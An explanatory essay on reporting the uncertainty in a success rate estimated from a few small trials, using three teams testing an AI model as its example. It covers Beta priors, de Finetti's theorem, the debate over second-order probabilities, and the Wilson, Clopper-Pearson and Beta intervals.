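# Reporting the uncertainty in a rate estimated from a few small independent trials

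## Trials, rates and the kinds of uncertainty in them

Many tests have only two outcomes. For example, a component holds or breaks, a person carries a certain genetic marker or does not, and an AI system completes a task or fails. The share of successes in several runs of such a test is an estimate of the rate, which is the share that would succeed if testing continued indefinitely under the same conditions. The estimate is usually close with thousands of results but can be far off with ten. If two or three groups collect ten results each and disagree, they may not all be estimating the same rate. Statisticians have studied these problems since the eighteenth century. They matter most where results are scarce or expensive, as they often are in forensic science and in the testing of advanced AI systems.

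### Three teams and one task

Suppose three teams independently test the same AI model on the same task, with 10 attempts each. Team A sees 0 successes, Team B sees 1 and Team C sees 5. Together they see 6 successes in 30 attempts, or 20%.

An *attempt* is one run of the task, which either succeeds or fails. Team B made ten attempts and one succeeded. A *trial* is one team's full set of attempts, so the example has three trials and thirty attempts. Statistical writing often uses "trial" for a single attempt, which makes papers on this subject easy to misread. The *rate* is the unknown long-run share of attempts that would succeed under stated conditions, including the instructions, tools, time limit and grading method. If Team C allows the model an hour per attempt and Team A allows ten minutes, they are measuring different rates.

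A reader could take the 20% as an answer to any of three questions.

- **Will the next attempt succeed?** Even someone who knew that the rate was exactly 20% could only say that failure is four times as likely as success. More testing does not remove this kind of chance.
- **What is the rate?** Ten attempts leave a wide range of possible values. This is *rate uncertainty*, and it shrinks as a team makes more attempts.
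- **How much does the rate depend on who tests?** Perhaps Team A's setup has a true rate of 2% and Team C's a true rate of 50%. The differences between the true rates are the *between-trial variation*, and tau (τ) stands for their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a trial's rate from the average.

A spread-out curve over possible rates can represent either variation between trials or uncertainty about a rate, so the two are easy to confuse. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, distinguish them with an example. An AI agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another, and a tester picks the easier task with probability 0.25. The chance of success on a randomly picked task is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%, although neither task has that rate. Both rates are known, so the spread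 from 20% to 80% reflects only variation between the tasks. Teams can differ in the same way, in which case 20% might not be the rate of any one team.

### Counts and likelihood ratios

The number of successes in a fixed number of independent attempts, all with the same rate, is a *binomial count*. It varies from trial to trial by chance alone, so different counts do not by themselves show that the rates differ. At a rate of 20%, the probability of a success followed by nine failures is 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 0.027. The success could come at any of the ten attempts, so the probability of exactly one success in ten is about 0.27. In general, the probability of s successes in n attempts at rate p is the number of possible orders times pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

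If all three teams had a rate of 20%, each would see no successes about 11% of the time and five or more about 3% of the time. At least one of the three would see five or more about 10% of the time. So the results 0, 1 and 5 give some reason to suspect that the teams' rates differ, but they are far from proof.

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Team C's five successes have a probability of about 0.246 if its rate is 50% and about 0.026 if its rate is 20%, so the ratio is a little over 9 in favour of 50%. A larger sample can still give a modest ratio. *The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, a chapter of the online textbook *Bayes Rules!*, gives an example in which 30 of 50 polled voters support a candidate. That result has a probability of 0.115 if her true support is 60% and 0.042 if it is 50%, a ratio of 2.7.

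If someone thought rates of 20% and 50% equally probable for Team C before seeing the data, a likelihood ratio of 9 makes the odds nine to one in favor of 50%. Different starting odds would give a different result.

### From prior to posterior

A *prior* is a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the rate before seeing the data, and a *posterior* describes what they should believe afterwards. A tester who thinks every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible has a flat prior. After Team B's one success in ten, that tester's posterior is concentrated on low rates, with very little probability above 50%.

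The method goes back to Thomas Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which the Royal Society published in 1763, after his death. Bayes asked how probable it is that an event's probability lies between any two chosen values, given only how often the event has happened and failed to happen. He imagined throwing a ball onto a level table and drawing a line through the place where it stops, then repeatedly throwing a second ball and counting each throw as a success if the ball stops on a particular side of the line. The line's position fixes the success rate, and before the first throw every position is equally likely. An observer who hears only the successes and failures must infer where the line probably is.

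Bayes thought a flat prior also suits a rate about which one knows nothing, because it makes every possible count equally likely in advance. Before Team B starts, each result from 0 to 10 successes has a chance of 1 in 11. According to Richard Price, who found the essay among Bayes's papers, Bayes feared that others might not find the assumption reasonable, so he gave his reasons in a separate note and kept them out of the proofs.

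The *Beta distribution* is a convenient way to describe beliefs about a rate. It has two positive parameters, α and β, and its height at a rate p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α + β). Beta(1, 1) is flat. Beta(5, 5) has a hump centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Beta(20, 20) has a narrower hump with the same centre and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

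Updating needs only addition. The probability of s successes and f failures at rate p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by this probability, and multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The posterior is therefore Beta(α + s, β + f): add the successes to α and the failures to β. From a flat prior, and with each team on its own, the example gives:

| Team | Successes in 10 | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
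|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Beta(1, 11) | 8% | 8 points |
| B | 1 | Beta(2, 10) | 17% | 10 points |
| C | 5 | Beta(6, 6) | 50% | 14 points |

The mean is also the probability that the team's next attempt will succeed. Team A's mean is above zero because the flat prior has the same effect on it as adding one success and one failure to the team's results.

With so few attempts, the choice of prior matters a good deal. Bayes Rules!'s *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses* compares analysts who bring different priors to the same data, including an optimist who starts from Beta(14, 1) and "the clueless", who starts from Beta(1, 1). If Team C had five successes in ten attempts, the optimist's posterior mean would be 76%, while a sceptic who started from Beta(1, 10) would have a posterior mean of 29%. With 500 successes in 1,000 attempts, their posterior means would be about 51% and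 50%.

Calculations in Price's appendix to the essay show how slowly the uncertainty shrinks. He imagined a man who knows nothing about a lottery except the blanks and prizes he hears drawn. After ten blanks and one prize, the chance that the true ratio of blanks to prizes lies between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1 is only 7.7%. After 100 blanks and ten prizes it is 25%, and after 10,000 and 1,000 it is above 97%, for very nearly the same range. Price warned against treating the ratio of the counts as the ratio of the chances when either count is small. Team B, with nine failures and one success, has about as much evidence as the man had after ten blanks and one prize.

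AI researchers also use Beta distributions to describe how true rates differ across test items, rather than beliefs about one rate. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Polo and Mesquita, 2026) fits a mixture of Betas to the success probabilities of many items, each with only a few attempts, to estimate how often a system would succeed repeatedly over more attempts than were run. A narrow Beta for the rates of all possible teams would mean that it hardly matters who does the testing, whereas a narrow Beta for Team B's rate would mean that this one rate is well known.

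### Two kinds of interval

A *credible interval* is a range that contains the unknown rate with a stated probability, given a prior and the data. With a flat prior, Team C's 95% credible interval runs from 23% to 77%, so someone who accepts that prior can say the rate has a 95% probability of being in that range.

A *confidence interval* is a range computed by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions. One common procedure, the Wilson interval, gives Team C a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 76%. If many teams ran trials like Team C's and each computed its own interval this way, roughly 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% does not directly give the probability that Team C's particular interval contains it.

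The two ranges are almost identical in this case. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a paper on error bars for small tests of language models, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note that people commonly misread a confidence interval as a credible interval. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the usual textbook error bar is based.) They still judge both kinds of interval by how often each contains the true rate in simulations, which seems a reasonable standard for either.

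### Independence within a trial and between trials

All these calculations assume independence. Bayes called events independent when the happening of one neither raises nor lowers the probability of the rest. Within a trial, this has to hold once the rate is fixed. If the rate is unknown, seeing one result can change the probability an observer gives to the next. An observer with a flat prior gives the first attempt a 1 in 2 chance of success and, after seeing it succeed, gives the second a 2 in 3 chance. The probability rises because the observer has learned something about the rate the attempts share, not because the first attempt affected the second.

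Real dependence arises when one attempt affects another, or when something besides the rate affects several at once. The model might keep notes from earlier attempts, the team might rewrite its instructions after each failure, or a server fault might spoil four attempts in a row. Ten such attempts can carry much less information than ten independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. If a passage is hard for a model, the model will tend to miss several of its questions.

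Wrongly assuming that trials are independent can make intervals much too narrow. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) deals with correlated judgments from language models that judge the same items repeatedly. The study used human labels to check intervals for the false acceptance rate, which is how often the judges pass what they should reject. Intervals that assumed independence contained the human-labelled value in none of 42 settings. On one benchmark, they were about twelve times narrower than intervals from a statistical model that allowed for the correlation. But even that model's intervals contained the human-labelled value in only 57% of settings on a harder benchmark.

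Trials are independent if one team's results do not influence another's and no shared factor pushes their rates in the same direction. If teams A and B used the same faulty testing software, for example, their low counts would agree because of the software rather than the model, and would be weaker evidence than two separate findings. Milletarì and Kundu treat the tasks in a benchmark as independent draws from a wider population of tasks. They call this a modelling assumption, which may not suit tasks that are related or deliberately chosen. The same caution applies to teams, perhaps more strongly, since testers in a small field tend to know one another and share tools.

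The choice of independent unit also matters. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent evidence about tasks in general gives a standard error (the typical sampling error of the average) of 2.5 percentage points. Correctly treating the 20 tasks as the independent units gives 7.3 percentage points.

Their formula carries over to teams. With M trials of N attempts each, the variance of the average success rate is

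τ²/M + w/(MN),

where w is the average of p(1 − p) over the trials' true rates. Extra attempts reduce only the w/(MN) part. Suppose that the average rate across all possible teams is 20% and that τ is 20 percentage points, which makes w equal to 0.12. Three teams with ten attempts each then estimate the average with a standard error of about 13 points. If each team made 1,000 attempts, the standard error would still be almost 12. Nine teams with ten attempts each would bring it below 8, with ninety attempts in all instead of 3,000.

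## What it means to be uncertain about a probability, and when it matters

In the example of the three teams, a flat prior led to a 17% chance that Team B's next attempt succeeds, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for the rate. The 17% already reflects uncertainty about what will happen, and for many decisions it is the only number needed. The standard deviation of a rate is still meaningful and can add information, although some writers on probability have held that such a figure adds nothing, or that a probability of a probability makes no sense.

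### The regress objection

The objection to being uncertain about a probability comes from people who take a probability to be a person's degree of belief. Savage (1972) defended this view in *Foundations of Statistics* and accepted that, strictly, people cannot be ignorant of their own probabilities in the way they can be ignorant of a coin's weight. People find out their probabilities by questioning themselves, not by examining the coin.

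He had already described a gap in the theory, though, in the first edition of 1954. People feel surer of some probabilities than of others. Suppose a man thinks that all 32 possible results of five coin tosses are equally probable, but also that four or five heads is more probable than heads on the first two tosses. These opinions contradict each other, because the first implies that the probabilities are 6/32 and 8/32. Almost anyone would keep the first opinion and drop the second, but the theory doesn't explain why.

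An obvious repair is to add a second layer of probabilities that describe how sure a person is of the first. Savage thought that this faced insurmountable difficulties. Suppose a woman thinks that her probability for some event should be either 20% or 60%, and gives each an even chance. The average is 40%, and she should bet as if the probability were 40%. That average does the job of the single probability that the second layer was meant to replace, so she has gained nothing. And if the first layer can be uncertain, so can the second, which then needs a third, and so on without end. Even an endless series of layers would average out to one number. (Some forensic statisticians use a similar argument against putting an interval around a likelihood ratio.)

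Second-order probabilities, or probabilities about probabilities, are also hard to interpret. Pearl explains the difficulty in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987) before offering a solution. Once an event has happened or not, its probability is 1 or 0, so no observation can show that an earlier figure of 60% was true. If a probability is the reading on a mental thermometer that measures certainty, a second-order probability seems to require another thermometer to measure the reliability of the first.

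The argument depends on both layers being degrees of belief, and on people needing their beliefs only for betting on a single event. Neither assumption holds for a success rate.

*Measuring Uncertainty* (Hansson, 2009) rejects the assumption that the layers are alike. In its framework, the inner probability is an objective chance, such as a coin's tendency to land heads, and the outer one is a person's belief about that chance. Because these are different kinds of thing, the step from a chance to a belief about it does not repeat. *Second-Order Probabilities and Belief Functions* (Baron, 1987) compares an unknown probability with the population of New York City. A person can have a spread of beliefs about the population without needing beliefs about those beliefs, and the same seems true of the share of attempts at which an AI model would succeed.

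Some events, such as the bankruptcy of a particular company, have no obvious long-run rate. For these, Baron takes the "true" probability to be the one a person would assign after seeing some specified missing information. An auditor might say 90% but add that she has not seen the last three quarterly reports and might change her mind a good deal. Her spread describes the range of probabilities she might assign after reading them. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, has a similar idea called a definitive number, which is the number you would assign as the probability if you knew it.

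### Exchangeable sequences

A reply that relies on objective chances would not have satisfied Savage, since his theory has no place for them. But the mathematician Bruno de Finetti had proved a theorem that makes them unnecessary, and Savage presents it.

The theorem concerns sequences of successes and failures that a person judges to be *exchangeable*. This means that the probability they assign to any particular sequence depends only on how many successes and failures it contains, not on their order. A tester who judges ten trials exchangeable considers one success followed by nine failures exactly as probable as nine failures followed by one success.

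De Finetti showed that if a person regards an indefinitely long sequence as exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution M over rates from 0 to 1 that reproduces the person's beliefs. The probability of a particular pattern with s successes and f failures is

∫ pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ dM(p),

which is the average, over M, of the probability that the pattern would have if the rate were p and the attempts were independent. The converse also holds, since any average of this form gives an exchangeable sequence. So a person who does not believe in objective rates at all, but thinks that order is irrelevant, must reason as if there were an unknown rate with a distribution.

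Statements about the rate therefore become statements about outcomes. Suppose a statistician says that she does not know a coin's probability of heads but is sure that it is at most one half. Savage translates this to mean that she regards the tosses as exchangeable and, for every n, gives n heads in a row a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. Her distribution for the share of heads in a very long run is approximately M. This partly answers the complaint that nobody could ever check a probability of a probability, because a long enough run would show where in M the share of heads lies.

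The theorem also shows that averaging over the possible probabilities of heads loses information that matters for more than one toss. One person may be sure that a penny is fair, while another is sure that it is a trick penny, equally likely to be the kind that always lands heads or the kind that always lands tails. Both give heads a 50% probability on the first toss. For two heads in a row, the first person's probability is 25% and the second's is 50%, and these are ordinary probabilities of an ordinary event.

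The theorem applies only to a sequence that could continue indefinitely. If an urn holds one white ball and one black ball and someone draws both, the two possible orders are equally probable, but no distribution over rates makes it certain that the colours will differ. Exchangeability is also a judgement that a tester can get wrong. If a team rewrites its instructions after each failure, late successes are more probable than early ones, and there is no single rate for M to describe. Finally, someone whose M gives zero probability to rates between 4% and 6% will stay certain that the rate is not in that range, whatever the results.

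### Where the spread comes from

De Finetti's theorem shows that a distribution over rates makes sense, but not how to arrive at one. Pearl says people already know enough to form one. They are unsure of a probability when they can think of contingencies, his term for circumstances that are fairly likely to hold and would change the probability if they did.

Suppose you have two coins, an ordinary one and one made by a dishonest gambler. You might think the gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of being loaded to land heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of being loaded to land heads 40% of the time. Your overall probability of heads is then 50%, and the possible values have a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. The ordinary coin might be loaded too, but the chance is so small that there is almost no spread. This kind of uncertainty needs no special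 theory, because whether someone loaded the coin is an ordinary question of fact that the gambler could answer.

He also works through a football example from de Finetti. A team has a 40% chance of winning if everything goes against it. That chance rises by ten percentage points if its star player escapes suspension, ten if the field is dry and ten if the owners confirm a bonus. If those events have probabilities of 40%, 70% and 20%, the overall chance of a win is 53%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Suppose a committee member then confirms that the player will play, while the weather report favours a wet field by four to one. The chance of a win rises to about 56% and the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points. New evidence can also widen the spread. Proof that the gambler had tried to load his coin would leave the probability of heads at 50% but make it much less secure.

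De Finetti warned that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread at all. If the list included the exact speed and spin of the toss, the probability of heads would jump between almost 0 and almost 1. In response, Pearl excludes consequences of the event, such as a bell that rings when the coin lands heads, and uses only the level of detail that people ordinarily consider. That general rule is rather loose. For a success rate, the stated conditions determine more precisely which contingencies to include. For example, doubts about the time limit belong in the spread only if the conditions leave the limit open. If the conditions fixed every random number that the software draws, each attempt might be certain to succeed or certain to fail, and a rate of 20% would no longer describe anything.

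Pearl concludes that probabilities of probabilities add nothing, because any model that lists the contingencies already contains the spread. Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987) reaches a similar conclusion: an ordinary joint distribution can always replace the two layers of probability. I think both are right, but only about notation. A report that gives only "50%" omits the spread that a joint distribution over the type of coin and the result of the toss would contain. If anything, their argument favours fuller reporting, since it shows that the missing information is ordinary information about the world.

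### Whether one distribution is enough

Other critics accept the second layer but think that using a single distribution assumes too much knowledge. Gärdenfors and Sahlin (1983), in *Decision making with unreliable probabilities*, represent a person's beliefs by a class of probability distributions together with a measure of how reliable each one is. In an earlier example of theirs, Miss Julie is invited to bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match very well and expects it to be even. She knows nothing about the players in the second. She has heard that one player in the third is excellent and the other hopeless, but not which is which. Her probability that a given player wins is 50% in every match, but Gärdenfors and Sahlin think that she may reasonably treat the bets differently.

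Hosni (2012), in *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty*, traces the same complaint through economics. He quotes David Schmeidler's remark that two opposite events each get a probability of one half when the information about them is symmetric, however much or little there is. Itzhak Gilboa goes further, arguing that if people could reason their way to a probability, they could convince others by the same reasoning, and that calling the probability subjective gives no reason to choose one number over another.

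Peter Walley's 1991 theory of imprecise probabilities replaces a single probability with a lower and an upper one. The lower probability of an event is the most a person would pay for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens. The upper probability is the least for which the person would sell that bet. The gap between them shows how little the person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares this to a committee in which each member has an ordinary probability, and the lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest among the members.

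For success counts, one version of this approach starts with every Beta prior whose two parameters add up to 2. Before any attempts, the probability of success ranges from 0 to 1. After s successes in n attempts, it ranges from s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2). The range is 0 to 17% for Team A, 8% to 25% for Team B and 42% to 58% for Team C. After 100 attempts, it would be about 2 percentage points wide.

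Bayesians can answer Schmeidler's complaint about single probabilities by using a distribution over rates, which shows how much information lies behind the estimate. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500) both have a mean of 50%, but one success moves the first to 67% and the second to barely more than 50%. Miss Julie's matches differ in the same way. If she watched the players for ten minutes, her probability for the even match would hardly change, while in the mismatch she would soon be almost certain of the winner. If she has to bet once and immediately, a Bayesian sees no reason for her to treat the matches differently, though many people would.

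Gilboa's point is harder to answer. A tester who knows nothing about the task might reasonably ask what justifies the exact probability of 1 in 11 that a flat prior gives to ten successes in ten attempts. But using a set of distributions does not remove the problem. If the set contained every Beta prior, including extremely narrow ones, the range would stay at 0 to 1 however many attempts the team made, because some priors would always be too narrow for the results to shift them much. Walley's approach avoids this by limiting how strongly the priors can resist the data, but the limit (here the total of 2) is also a choice that affects the result.

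A set of probabilities also does not determine what to do. Suppose a man's probability for some event ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet loses him $10 if the event happens and wins him $15 otherwise. Another wins him $15 if it happens and loses him $10 otherwise. Each bet has an expected loss at some probability in his range, so his theory may permit him to refuse both, although taking both guarantees him $5. Defenders of such theories reply that this is a fault only under a very demanding idea of rationality. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley called Walley's work a fine critique but objected, in a passage quoted in *What are imprecise probabilities good for?*, that a pair of numbers gives "a more complicated system".

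The two sides differ less in practice, because a Bayesian who reports the posterior under several reasonable priors gives readers much the same information as Walley's range does. Reporting the posterior under several priors seems worthwhile when there are only ten attempts.

### Several attempts at the same rate

For a single attempt, with no chance to learn anything beforehand, only the mean of the distribution matters. Howard says this and adds that the right figure is the mean rather than the median, which people sometimes suggest. The chance of success is the sum of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability, and that sum is the mean.

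With several attempts this is no longer true. Three people might all have beliefs about the rate with a mean of 10%. The first knows the rate is exactly 10%. The second thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 20%. The third has a Beta(1, 9) belief, whose density is highest at 0 and falls as the rate rises, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

| Belief about the rate | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten | Three or more in ten | Two successes in two | Expected successes in ten |
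|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 10% | 65.1% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| 0 or 20%, equally likely | 10% | 44.6% | 16.1% | 2.0% | 1 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 52.6% | 12.4% | 1.8% | 1 |

The first figure for ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. The second person believes there is a 50% chance that success is impossible and a 50% chance that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. In the latter case, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89.3%, so the overall chance is half that, or 44.6%. With the Beta(1, 9) belief, the probability of no success in n attempts is 9/(9 + n), so the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 9/19, or 52.6%.

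Uncertainty about the rate makes the attempts tend to succeed or fail together, so there are more runs with no successes and more with several, while the expected number of successes stays at one. For example, the probability that two attempts both succeed is the average of p², which equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The square of the mean is 0.01 for all three people. The variance is 0 for the first person and 0.01 for the second, so the probability of two successes is 0.01 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

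The differences grow with the number of attempts. If the rate is exactly 10%, at least one success in 100 attempts is almost certain. Under the Beta(1, 9) belief, the probability is 92%. For the person who thinks the rate is either 0 or 20%, it never exceeds 50%, however many attempts are made.

Using only a reported mean to calculate what would happen over many attempts can be a mistake, because it overstates the chance of at least one success and understates the chance of several. When one success would be enough to cause harm, allowing for uncertainty lowers the estimated risk only if the mean stays fixed, and in a small trial it usually does not. Team A saw no successes. An observer who took its rate to be exactly zero would expect none in ten more attempts, while an observer who started from a flat prior would give at least one success a probability of 48%.

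The standard deviation is not quite enough for these calculations either. According to Howard, the probability of a given number of successes in n exchangeable trials depends on the first n moments of the distribution (the averages of p, p², p³, ..., pⁿ). For example, Beta(1, 9) gives a 52.6% chance of at least one success in ten trials, while a two-point distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 48.5%. Readers who need such figures are better off with the whole distribution, or with the counts and prior so they can rebuild it.

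All of this assumes that the attempts share one rate. *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities* (Myers, 1993) compares two interpretations of a 50% probability that a rate is 25% and a 50% probability that it is 75%. In the first, the rate is redrawn before every attempt, so a hundred attempts behave exactly as they would at a fixed rate of 50%. In the second, the rate is drawn once and stays the same for every attempt. If each success scores +1 and each failure −1, the expected total is zero in both cases, but in the second the total after a hundred attempts will usually be near +50 or −50.

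Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what each total is worth to the gambler. He can ignore it if he cares only about his average winnings, but not if a loss of 30 would ruin him. His chance of ruin is about 0.2% if the rate is exactly 50%, but almost 50% if the rate is either 25% or 75% and he must choose one casino for the day. Myers presents this as a correction to earlier writers who claimed that the full distribution never changes a decision. Pearl had made that claim only for a bet on a single event.

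Myers dismisses a rate that is redrawn for each attempt as unrealistic, because probabilities in the world do not change without our knowledge. He is right about a single coin or a single team, but a redrawn rate describes attempts by different people well. Suppose half of all possible teams have a rate of 0 and half have a rate of 20%. If one team, picked at random, makes ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 44.6%. If ten teams, each picked at random, make one attempt each, the chance is 65.1%. Predicting what will happen therefore requires knowing whether the attempts will come from one source or many, as well as how much the rates vary.

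Spread also matters when a rule refers to the rate itself. Baron mentions a legal requirement that the probability of a nuclear accident be below a specified number. The best estimate may be below the limit even though missing information could push it above. If the limit is 15%, all three people in the table have estimates below it. But the person who thinks the rate is either 0 or 20% gives a 50% probability that the rate is above the limit, and the person with the Beta(1, 9) belief gives 23%.

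### Learning, and the value of more testing

The wider the spread of possible probabilities, the more a new result should change the estimate. Hansson's example is a coin found among a dead cardsharp's belongings. It has a 25% chance of always landing tails, a 50% chance of being fair and a 25% chance of always landing heads, so the probability of heads is 50%. If it lands heads once, it cannot be a coin that always lands tails. The other two possibilities become equally probable, and the estimate rises to 75%. If you knew the coin was fair, a toss would not change your estimate.

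One success raises the estimate by the variance divided by the mean, and one failure lowers it by the variance divided by one minus the mean. In the table, one success leaves the first person's estimate at 10%, raises the second's to 20% and raises the third's to 18%. Ten failures in a row leave the first estimate at 10% and lower the others to about 2% and 5%. The estimates after one success and after one failure differ by the variance divided by the product of the mean and one minus the mean. Hansson proves that the most obvious measure of how far such evidence moves an estimate equals a standard measure of spread.

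Howard points out that this holds for any coin whose fairness is at all in doubt, and he applies it to nuclear power. If several plants share a low but uncertain failure probability, one failure can considerably raise the probability of another. Accident investigators often reason this way when they conclude that an accident must have been more probable than everyone thought. Hansson argues that this can be a legitimate revision, though some psychologists would call it hindsight bias.

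A large spread is also a reason to test more before deciding, even if the decision concerns only one attempt. Suppose a company expects one attempt to break into its system. A break-in would cost $10 million, and a safeguard certain to prevent it costs $1.5 million. If the company knows the rate is exactly 10%, the expected loss is $1 million, so it should not buy the safeguard. More testing could not change that decision, because the company already knows the rate.

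Now suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0 or 20%. The expected loss is still $1 million, so without further information the company should still not buy the safeguard. But if it could learn the rate first, it would buy the safeguard only if the rate were 20%, where the expected loss is $2 million. Its average cost would be half of $1.5 million, or $750,000, so learning the rate is worth $250,000.

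Ten test attempts at the same rate would provide most of that value. The company would buy the safeguard if at least one succeeded, which would happen 44.6% of the time and add about $670,000 to the average cost. The 5.4% chance that the rate is 20% and all ten tests fail would add about $107,000. The total is about $777,000, a saving of $223,000. A single test attempt would save only $50,000. Howard shows that knowing whether the event itself will happen is worth at least as much as knowing its definitive number. Here that knowledge would be worth $850,000, because the company would buy the safeguard only in the 10% of cases in which the break-in was going to succeed.

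The value of testing depends on more than the spread. Pearl uses David Spiegelhalter's example of a patient with a 10% chance of stomach cancer. A doctor may be unwilling to act on the 10% before asking questions, but willing to act on the same 10% afterwards, when further questions would change little. If the patient refuses to answer any questions, Pearl notes, the doctor's 10% becomes no more secure. The doctor is as uncertain about the patient's condition as before, but there is no longer any point in waiting.

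*When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* uses this to make a general criticism of official advice on risk analysis, which urges analysts to display their uncertainty about probabilities. According to the paper, such a display is often worth nothing, particularly when someone must take a final action on the information available now. That is correct for the company if the break-in attempt is tonight, or if the safeguard costs $2.5 million, because the company would then refuse to buy it even at a rate of 20%. But a published test result has many readers, and the people who run the test seldom know which of them will face one attempt or a hundred, or who could still pay for more testing.

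## Reporting one small trial, including one with no successes

A team that has made ten attempts can serve most readers by reporting the number of attempts, the number of successes, the conditions and an interval. The counts let readers apply their own priors, and the interval shows everyone else how little ten attempts establish. The common formulas for the interval give noticeably different answers at ten attempts, and the best-known one fails if there are no successes.

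### Four intervals

Write p̂ for the observed share of successes, s/n. The *normal approximation*, which is the usual textbook error bar, gives the 95% interval

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

It treats the observed share as if it followed a bell curve around the true rate, and 95% of such a curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. It calculates the standard deviation using p̂ in place of the unknown true rate. If no attempt succeeds, p̂ is zero, so the calculated standard deviation is zero too.

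The *Wilson interval* keeps the bell curve but avoids that substitution. It contains every rate p for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard deviations, using the standard deviation that p itself implies. With z = 1.96, this means solving (p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n for p, which gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The centre of this interval is roughly the share the team would have seen with two more successes and two more failures.

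The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower end is the rate at which s or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which s or fewer successes would have that probability. If s is zero, the lower end is zero.

The *Beta interval* is the middle 95% of the posterior. With a flat prior, it runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). The Clopper-Pearson interval also uses Beta percentiles, but its lower end comes from Beta(s, n − s + 1) and its upper end from Beta(s + 1, n − s). The flat prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The lower Clopper-Pearson end omits the success and the upper end omits the failure, so the interval is wider than the Beta interval.

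| Team | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 of 10) | 0 to 0 | 0 to 27.8% | 0 to 30.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| B (1 of 10) | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.8% to 40.4% | 0.3% to 44.5% | 2.3% to 41.3% |
| C (5 of 10) | 19.0% to 81.0% | 23.7% to 76.3% | 18.7% to 81.3% | 23.4% to 76.6% |

The normal interval for Team A contains only zero, as if the trial had shown that success is impossible, and the one for Team B includes negative rates. The other three methods give usable intervals, and for Team C all four intervals are fairly close.

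Suppose the true rate is 10% and a team makes ten attempts. The normal interval will contain the true rate only 65% of the time, mostly because the team has a 35% chance of seeing no successes. The Wilson and Beta intervals will contain it 93% of the time, and the Clopper-Pearson interval almost 99%. No formula can give exactly 95% coverage at every rate, because ten attempts have only eleven possible success counts. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% at every rate, but its intervals are wider.

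### How the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on 80,000 simulated datasets. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 attempts). For every dataset they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, then counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate.

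The normal interval contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 attempts, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results to see how much their average varies, also fell short of its stated coverage. It cannot help Team A, because resampling ten failures always gives ten failures. The Wilson and flat-prior Beta intervals reached their stated coverage at all four sample sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval.

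The Beta interval was almost certain to perform well in the simulation, which used a flat distribution both to generate the true rates and as the prior. When the true rates come from the same distribution that the analyst uses as a prior, a 95% credible interval contains the rate 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size.

The reruns in which the prior did not match the distribution of true rates are more informative. Bowyer and colleagues kept a flat prior for the analysis but drew the rates from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100), and also fixed the rate at 50%, 80% and 95%. With the mismatched distributions, the Beta intervals tended to be too wide, but the problem shrank quickly as the data grew. The coverage of the Beta intervals generally stayed at least as good as that of the normal interval.

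These reruns are part of their reply to the objection that priors are arbitrary. They also say they chose a flat prior so that the results, not someone's opinion of the model, would determine the error bars. They concede that a well-informed prior could give a narrower interval, but only if the information is right, and testers seldom have such reliable information.

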